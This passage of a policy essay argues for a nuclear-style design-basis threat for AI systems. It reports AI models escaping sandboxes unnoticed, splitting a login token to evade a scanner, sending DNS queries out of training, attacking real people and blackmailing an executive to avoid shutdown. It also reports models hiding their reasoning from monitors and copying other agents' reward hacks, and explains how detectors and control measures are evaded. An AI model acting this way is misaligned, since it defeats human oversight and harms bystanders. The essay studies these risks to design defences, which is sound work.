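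The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The newest model that AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate doesn't rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

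AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down its working. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't see steps the model doesn't write down, so dangerous actions that once required visible planning may no longer require it.

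A more capable model isn't necessarily more inclined to misbehave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its November model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

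UK AISI found a similar reversal in an earlier series of models. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem.

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the inclination that Anthropic measured fell by more than 90%, while AISI's sandbox test suggests that the ability to escape unnoticed grew. The two tests differ too much to multiply their results into an overall risk. But anyone who based a security plan on one model's good behaviour would have to redo it for the next model. The NRC avoids this problem by giving operators no credit for the chance that terrorists will lose interest.

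### Recognising a test

Nuclear guards know when a mock attack is coming, which may make them look better prepared than they are. The people playing the attackers, however, have no reason to hold back. When the system under test is also the possible attacker, it may recognise the exercise and behave well until it ends.

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

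Anthropic tried to detect when Mythos 5.2 acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it, by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. An automated judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and gave 6 or more if the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

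The post criticises Anthropic's published assessment for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap. If 300 test runs show no misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 1% by the usual 95% standard. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 remain in which it didn't, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 22%. The 1% figure is right if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but if suspicion is the reason for the good behaviour, only the 22% figure is very informative about ordinary use. More runs of the same kind won't settle which is the case, but comparing otherwise similar runs with and without the suspicion might.

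Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the four hacking incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude's mistake is easy to understand in those cases, but harder to excuse in AISI's own incident that July, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task.

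In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that incident in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

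Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that none of it is real. This seems right, since a model that misidentifies a real situation as a simulation can do the same damage as one that identifies it correctly. It does leave testers with an awkward asymmetry, because good behaviour counts for rather little when the model suspects a test.

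### Training against a detector

If developers penalise a model whenever a detector catches it cheating, the model may learn to evade the detector as well as, or instead of, learning not to cheat.

Suppose there are two ways to cheat. The detector catches 95% of attempts by the first and 60% of attempts by the second. A model that picks at random gets away with

½ × 5% + ½ × 40% = 22.5% of its attempts

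whereas one that always chooses the less well-guarded way gets away with 40%.

Terrorists have to study a plant to find its weakest entrance, but training can steer a model toward the cheating that is least often caught without the model planning anything. For example, a model might try two ways of cheating 100 times each, with 5 attempts of the first kind and 40 of the second escaping detection. If training makes each way more common in proportion to how often it goes unpunished, the model would use the second eight times as often as the first in the next round.

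| Round of training | Attempts that use the less guarded way | Attempts that escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 89% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 39.5% |

By the third round, a model that began by choosing at random does almost as well as one that had information about the weak point from the start.

Real training would probably also make the model cheat less, which is why developers would do it. Suppose the total number of attempts halves over the same period, from 200 to 100. The detector's alarms fall from 155 to about 61, but undetected cheating falls only from 45 to about 39. Developers who judged the training by the alarms would greatly overestimate how much it had helped.

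Experiments have produced this effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarises a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read the reasoning of models doing programming tasks. The monitor could detect reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the models intensively, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. Vaid also cites 2026 work in which researchers penalised only the models' final actions. Concealment still arose, and it carried over to tasks the models hadn't seen.

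A developer can keep one detector out of training and use it only for a final check. This protects the detector only if the developer doesn't keep adjusting the training until the model passes. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing the final check, and a developer tries ten versions, all bad in different ways. The chance that at least one passes is about 65%, and the developer may then release that version in good faith.

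### Many copies of one model

Companies guard against dishonest employees by having a colleague check important work. If 1 employee in 100 would sabotage a program and the company picks the reviewer at random, the chance that author and reviewer are both saboteurs is about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose instead that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being inclined to sabotage, and that one copy writes the program while another reviews it. Both copies have the same weights, so if one has the inclination, the other probably does too. The chance that both are saboteurs stays at about 1 in 100, and adding more copies as reviewers hardly reduces it. This is a common-cause failure, like the mechanic leaving the valves of both pumps shut. It matters because developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A monitor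 from a different company should help, but nobody can assume that its mistakes are independent.

Misbehaviour can also spread among agents that don't start out misbehaving. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test, but they could submit honest code that failed or report the fault.

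When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Part of the jump from 7% came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 44% cheated. Under the same instructions, a single accepted cheat in the record still raised the rate from 44% to 96% for the model Vaid used most.

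Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected, but the code still showed them how to pass.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the planted cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating. The share was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

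The effect also had clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work.

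Like the Hugging Face break-in, they suggest that a design basis would need separate entries for the group and the individual model.

### Uncertain motives

Security planners know roughly what human attackers want, whether money, revenge or a political result. A model's motives are harder to establish because different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. A model that is honest because it has adopted its developers' aims gets the same score as one that is honest because it has learned that the program scoring its work rewards honesty.

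Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate.

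Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should keep the promise when it believes the leadership values honesty, whatever it believes about the grader.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
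|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided strongly with the grader, and its reasoning often made this choice explicit. The researchers found the same upward trend on average across 14 programming tests that used harmless style differences, such as single or double quotation marks.

They had first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. That makes the result more convincing, but the result applies only to programming tasks and to versions of o3 that users never received. The invented documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them.

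The experiment measures whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does, but it can't show why the model cares. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The two behave alike while a grader is watching. Without a grader, the first loses what guided it and might become careless or erratic, while the second has no further reason to cooperate and might carry out a plan. A company would need different defences against each.

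More training won't necessarily remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward won't be penalised. The NRC assumes the worst about motive, which is that attackers are "willing to kill or be killed". A company can do something similar by requiring its safeguards to work against both kinds of model. Like nuclear operators, it will spend money on defences that may turn out to be unnecessary.

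### How close is the comparison with an insider?

Planners have looked to several older fields for help with such an adversary. Safety engineers have the most careful methods for arguing that a failure is unlikely, but the failures they study mostly come from unplanned interactions between parts that nobody designed to cause harm. Computer security deals with intelligent attackers, but usually in systems whose separate parts people can understand. Physical security specialists write down the threat they must defend against and test their defences with mock attacks. Game theorists have helped to randomise patrols at Los Angeles airport, so that someone who studies the guards can't count on finding a gap. Their method works best when planners know what the attacker can do, but they often don't know what a new model can do.

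The closest match is probably the insider, an employee who needs access to do the job and may abuse it. A bank can't stop its tellers from handling money, and a company can't get much programming out of a model that isn't allowed to access its code. In both cases the organization decides how much access to give, and giving less means less work gets done.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, want the US government to apply this comparison to its own AI systems. They point out that official definitions of insider risk have two main elements, authorised access and actions that damage national security. AI models increasingly have authorised access, since the military now runs them on classified networks. The definitions don't require malice, so an agency could plan for a model that leaks secrets without first deciding whether the leak would be malicious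 or accidental.

Most existing rules, however, refer to "a person" or "personnel", and programmes built on them may not cover a model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past both. They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

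They call the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable". This describes the damage fairly, because a leaked secret does the same harm whoever leaked it, but it is a less accurate guide to prevention.

| | Human insider | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Goes home and talks in private | Developer can record everything it does on the developer's systems |
| Staged temptations | Hard to make convincing, and hard to repeat | Developer can run thousands, though the model may recognise them |
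| Skills | Employer learns about them from past work | Developer can train a copy to attempt the harmful task and see how well it does |
| Colleagues | Few are likely to share a plot | Copies may all have the same inclination |
| Motives | Mostly familiar | Poorly understood |

The first three differences mostly favour the AI developer, and the last two favour the attacker. Assigning a second reviewer at random, for example, is an excellent control on employees but nearly useless on copies of one model. An agency that applied its personnel rules to AI unchanged would therefore keep some controls that no longer work, and might neglect stronger ones that it could never use on people.

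### Measuring, watching and setting an expiry date

Supporters of a written design-basis threat for AI can build on those advantages. An AI developer can study the possible attacker in its own laboratory, whereas the NRC's staff had to infer an attacking force's possible capabilities from reports about terrorist cells.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, builds part of a safety case from tests of two abilities that a model would probably need to pursue hidden aims. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, and stealth is its ability to reason about how to get around oversight. A model that fails the tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, and the paper argues that this is true of the latest Gemini models at the time.

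Like other capability arguments, this one holds whatever the model's motives are, as long as the model tried when it was tested. Training a copy to do well at the dangerous task reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the model held back. Testers can also credit a model with a skill it lacks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability, so a model that appears to have solved a hard problem may only have exploited a flaw in the test.

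The second advantage is close observation. No employer could read everything its staff wrote at work in a year, but when Anthropic searched its transcripts after the hacking incidents, Claude reviewed all 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. People could not have read that many, but the reviewer came from the same family of models as those under investigation, which brings back the problem of shared failures.

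The advantage may also shrink. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report published in May 2026, AISI interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, non-profits and universities about how oversight might change. Some of the changes had arrived by December. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

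Another advantage developers have over nuclear operators is that they can change the adversary. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, and these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Planners should still be careful about relying on such measures, because they act on a model's inclinations, which are the hardest thing to verify.

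The remaining objection is that any description of the threat will soon be out of date. One answer is to give the description an expiry date. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time.

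Suppose the shortest project that could do serious harm would take a skilled person 100 hours, and today's best model can manage 25. The company has a fourfold margin. Two doublings use it up, so it lasts

3.6 months × log₂ 4 = 7.2 months

A larger margin buys surprisingly little extra time.

| Margin between the model and the dangerous task | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
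| 4 times | 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 100 times | 24 months |

These are upper limits in practice. A model that succeeds at a dangerous project one time in ten is already a problem, especially if it can make many attempts. It will reach that point well before it succeeds half the time. Progress also jumps when a new model appears, and its pace may change. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that the relevant abilities and inclinations will change suddenly as models grow.

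The NRC has never needed to work at this speed. Its staff review the threat about twice a year, which would nearly be fast enough, but the orders that strengthened the DBT came about 19 months after the September 11 attacks. At the rate METR reports, the length of the tasks that models can complete would have grown almost fortyfold in that time.

The EU's code of practice already contains part of the idea, since its safety margin has to allow for possible changes as well as for errors (Apollo Research, 2026). The code doesn't convert the margin into a number of months, but a company could. The company could also make the description expire early whenever it trained a new model, gave an existing one better tools, or began running many more copies together. If the expiry date passed before testers had finished a new assessment, the company would have to reduce the model's access until they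 had.

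## The proposal to write a design basis for AI, 2024 to 2026

An expiry date can only apply to a threat that has been written down, and none of the company policies compared earlier describes a threat as fully as a nuclear plant's rules do. In a November 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that AI developers borrow the nuclear method. They wrote it for a conference on companies' AI safety frameworks that the UK's AI Safety Institute organised in Berkeley, California.

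Companies often explore the dangers of AI through scenarios, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or undermine an election. Each scenario may be sensible, but a company can't tell when it has written enough of them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to bound the possibilities. Engineers can justify a worst case for each kind of event and design for it, or they can estimate how likely events of each severity are. AI developers don't have the frequency data needed for the second method, so they can use only the first.

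Bloomfield and Rushby give no examples of design-basis events for AI, and they doubt that anyone could easily list enough of them. A reactor faces projectiles, earthquakes and floods, and engineers can measure each on a scale, such as metres of water for a flood. Nobody has a comparable scale for deception. A model that tells one enormous lie may be easier to catch than one that tells a thousand small ones, so a safeguard against the first may not work against the second.

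They also distinguish two kinds of resilience, meaning a system's ability to recover from a shock. Engineers can often achieve resilience to events within the design basis with duplicate equipment and fault-tolerant designs. Resilience to events beyond the design basis is harder because it has to cover both threats that somebody knew about but dismissed and threats that nobody thought of.

Preparing for unexpected attacks can weaken a company's defenses against expected ones. A company that monitors its AI agents with models from three different developers is more likely to catch something unexpected. But it has three systems to maintain, and they may handle expected attacks less well than one carefully tuned monitor would.

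Some harms also can't be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want anyone deciding whether to release a system to ask how much harm it could do before they noticed the mistake, and whether they could then reverse it.

### A safety case for a deceptive model

A safety case would normally include a list of events. Feakins and colleagues reworked earlier sketches of AI safety cases into an example that covers two hazardous events. One is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue hidden aims later.

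The argument starts with the claim that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. To support this, the developer must give evidence for each stage that it has controlled each hazardous event during development, at deployment and afterwards. Feakins and colleagues draw the evidence from existing research, including work on filtering training data and on training models not to scheme. One earlier AI safety case used only test results to support its claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and did not explain why those results justified the claim.

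The example shows where an acceptance criterion would help. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further. If agents carried out 20,000 tasks a day and schemed in 1% of them, there would be 200 cases a day. The rate in ordinary work might be far lower than in a test, but the person accepting the risk would still need to know how many cases are acceptable.

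Catastrophic harm makes this decision harder. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, and Feakins and colleagues point out that if extinction is infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes the product infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. This principle doesn't really solve the problem, because no cost is excessive when the possible loss is infinite. With a design basis, assessors avoid the multiplication by checking whether safeguards hold in a specified event, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the events it leaves out.

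Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. They chose two of many to illustrate the method.

### An illustrative design basis for a coding agent

The design basis below is an illustration. No company or regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are invented.

An AI company runs 2,000 copies of a coding agent, which together make 20,000 changes to its software each day. Some of that software trains and monitors the company's models. The company has to show that its safeguards would hold in three events:

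- The agents hide a weakness in the monitoring software.
- The agents use a login that nobody gave them to enter another company's systems.
- The agents send a model's weights out of the company, either all at once or in small pieces over several months.

The third event has a fast and a slow version because a safeguard that handles a large leak may miss a small one, as reactor engineers learned from Three Mile Island. The table describes the adversary.

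| Feature | What the company assumes |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Everything that a copy trained to attack has managed in tests, and tasks four times as long |
| Knowledge | All the source code, staff messages and this design basis, but not which changes auditors will pick for extra checks |
| Access | The agents' normal permissions, plus one stolen login |
| Cooperating copies | All 2,000, along with any reviewer that runs on the same model |
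| Aims | Either to score well by any means or to weaken human control in secret |

The company also assumes that one safeguard has already failed, whichever would help the agents most. This is the reactor designers' single-failure rule.

Much of what this adversary does has a precedent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its results on GitHub, a public site, though it had been told to post them only on Slack, the company's messaging service. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate.

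The evidence that a model might try to weaken human control comes mainly from experiments, such as one in which models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. The company includes the aim of weakening human control because the harm could be irreversible.

The company excludes three threats and records a reason for each. It leaves out employees who knowingly help the agents because its personnel security programme already deals with them, and foreign intelligence services because stopping the best of them would take a government's help. It also leaves out an agent that wins over staff through months of conversation, because nobody has a good test for that. The last exclusion is the least comfortable, and it has the same weakness as OpenAI's measurability test.

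The acceptance criterion for the first event is that the agents have less than a 1% chance of getting any hidden weakness into use. Reviewers check every change, so it might seem enough for them to miss fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. But if 100 agents try at once, and reviewers miss each attempt independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

To meet the criterion against 100 attempts, reviewers could miss only about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, they would have to catch 30,000 planted attempts without a miss to show this. If each attempt took a person ten minutes to review, the test would take 5,000 hours. The attempts would also have to be varied, because catching 30,000 versions of one trick would show little about whether reviewers could catch a different one.

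Changing the procedure would be much easier. The company could hold every change for a day. If it caught a single attempt, it would cancel the whole batch and stop all the agents until staff understood what had happened. The agents would then succeed only if every attempt in the batch went undetected, so their best plan would be to make just one. A 1% miss rate would now be enough, and testers could demonstrate it with 300 planted attempts.

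False alarms limit how widely the company can use this rule. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 harmless change in 10,000 and the company makes 20,000 changes a day, false alarms would stop work about twice a day and the company would get little done. It could instead apply the rule only to the monitoring and training software. With 50 changes a day to that software, a false alarm would stop work about once every 200 days.

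Physical limits are more useful for the third event. If the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and the network lets the agents send out only 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a complete copy would take 200 days, however clever the agents were. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer such arguments to probabilities. Their example is that a civil reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The network argument fails, though, if the agents find a route that the limit doesn't cover.

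For the test, the company trains a copy of the agent to attack and runs it in a sealed replica of the network. Because the copy is trying to succeed, it matters less whether it knows it is being tested, although it might still hold back. Outside testers also write attacks that the company doesn't see in advance.

The design basis expires after six months, since at METR's estimated rate of progress a fourfold margin lasts about seven. It expires sooner if the company:

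- trains a new model or gives the agents new tools or permissions
- runs more than 2,000 copies
- uses one of its detectors in training
- learns of an incident anywhere that the three events don't cover.

OpenAI's response to the model that posted to GitHub shows what a revision might involve. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

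### Provisions for what lies outside

Any list will miss some attacks, so a company also needs safeguards that work against attacks nobody predicted. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises that document in detail.

OpenAI says that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The isolation doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster from the internet.

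Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the company's isolated environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim that these environments were impossible to breach.

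If the barriers fail, staff can stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If this system breaks down, the models' output stops.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that matches internet names with addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that stopping the work took two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

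A 35-second halt would have removed most of that delay, but only after somebody had decided to use it. If detection were as fast as in September, a model would still have about 18 minutes before a person began to look.

These measures are also strongest where models have the least access. Once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, Slack, and OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a large change in the danger. OpenAI still monitors everything the model does, but it relies less on isolation and more on alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The coding agents in the illustration would be at this stage. Control Room covers research work, so a company with such agents would need a similar switch for them. Somebody would also have to keep essential software running after the agents stopped.

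### Three verdicts on one method

Suppose the company in the illustration has a new alignment method that trains the coding agent to stop and report when a safeguard blocks it, instead of looking for a way round. In 100,000 ordinary tasks, the number of times the agent gets round a safeguard falls from 400 to 2. Then a researcher discovers that the agent ignores its training every time it reads a false note in a file that the security team has approved an exception.

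| Judge | Verdict | What to fund next |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case researcher | The method fails, because one input defeats it | Research into why the note works, and methods that hold for every input |
| Average-case researcher | The method works, with 200 times fewer failures | Larger samples of real work, and training on the failures that remain |
| Design-basis assessor | The method helps, but the safeguards must meet the criterion without it | Approvals that agents can't forge, then 300 planted attacks on the review process |

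The adversary in the design basis could produce the note, because one agent could leave it in a file that other agents read. The assessor therefore gives the training no credit towards the 1% limit. The company should still use the training, because reviewers who deal with 2 incidents instead of 400 have more time for each.

If only the head of security could have written the note, the assessor might have treated it as outside the design basis. That would save money if the boundary was right, but the worst-case researcher's worry would have been justified if an agent later found a way to write in the head of security's name.

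The average-case researcher, meanwhile, is the most likely to notice the small, endlessly repeated harms that Bloomfield and Rushby want companies to consider.

The assessor's projects would probably reduce the danger soonest for a company that already runs such agents, because staff could finish them in months without having to understand the model. They would help less with a model so capable that no review process could catch it. Only the worst-case researcher's programme is aimed at that problem, and nobody knows whether it will succeed.

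### Objections and replies

A company that knows which events it must withstand may prepare for those and little else. It helps to keep some attacks secret until the test and to add new ones after every incident. OpenAI found that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use, so preparing for a test isn't always wasted effort. But OpenAI also concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This objection to a design basis is strongest when a company trains its model on the same tests it uses to approve it.

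Passing the tests may also make managers feel safer than they are. TEPCO's design tsunami made it easier for the company to put off preparing for a larger wave. The best protection is probably to publish what the tests excluded next to the result, so that anyone who reads that the agents passed also reads that nobody tested them for slowly winning over staff. This won't help if executives read only the result, so a company could also require some precautions, such as a working halt switch, even for an agent that passes every test.

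Companies also have a financial interest in assuming a weak adversary. In the illustration, every safeguard would be cheaper if the company assumed 200 cooperating copies instead of 2,000. GAO criticised the NRC for letting the staff who assessed the threat also collect the industry's objections to their assessment. An AI company could have one group estimate what the agents can do and another decide what the safeguards must withstand, with written reasons for any difference. Outsiders could then see which threats the company had left out because of cost.

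Companies don't always choose the cheaper course. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI wrote those standards itself. Separating the two groups lets others see a company's choice but not overrule it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue more broadly that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigour. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a limit somebody has already set, but Google DeepMind's framework described using one to set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West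 worry that officials who recognise these terms will approve military AI systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

The same could easily happen to "design basis" if, for instance, a company used the term for a list of worries with no limits or tests attached. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

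The illustration avoids part of the criticism. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that nobody can assess safety in the abstract, but the illustration concerns one agent in one workplace. It also sets a numerical limit that testers can check, although the limit is not demanding. On the industrial scale the two researchers reproduce, protective systems at the highest of four levels fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while a system that fails once in 100 is on the border between the two lowest levels.

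The more important objection is that the company chose the 1% itself. Khlaaf and Myers West recall the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. In the illustration, the company does both. To meet this objection, a legislature or regulator would have to set the limit. A better definition of "design basis" would not be enough.

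Khlaaf and Myers West also call fears about autonomous models speculative, a position that was easier to defend in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The last objection is that the approach suits machines made of parts that people understand. Safety engineers usually divide a system into components, specify what each should do and check them one by one. Nobody can do this inside a large language model. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, to be hard to apply to such complex networks. They also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages of training, because the stages affect one another.

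Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept the premise but draw a different conclusion. They call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and say that engineers should stop trying and instead put safeguards around the model, like the radar alarm in the runway example. The illustrative design basis takes this approach, with requirements that apply to logins, network limits, the review process and the halt switch. Engineers can inspect at least some of these in the usual way.

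Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this gets harder as AI does more of the work. When a language model performs nearly all of a system's functions, checking its output will probably require AI too. In the illustration, people can review 50 important changes a day but could not carefully read all 20,000. If the company uses another model to review the rest, it has to trust a second component that nobody fully understands.

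Their advice to give up on alignment also depends partly on their view that the most extreme threats are remote, because current technology is a long way from real intelligence. Progress since 2025 has weakened that argument. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has organised 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. That is five times the number in the illustration, and a review process that could contain 2,000 coding agents might not contain them. As agents become more capable, a company has a greater need for them to be aligned as well as contained.
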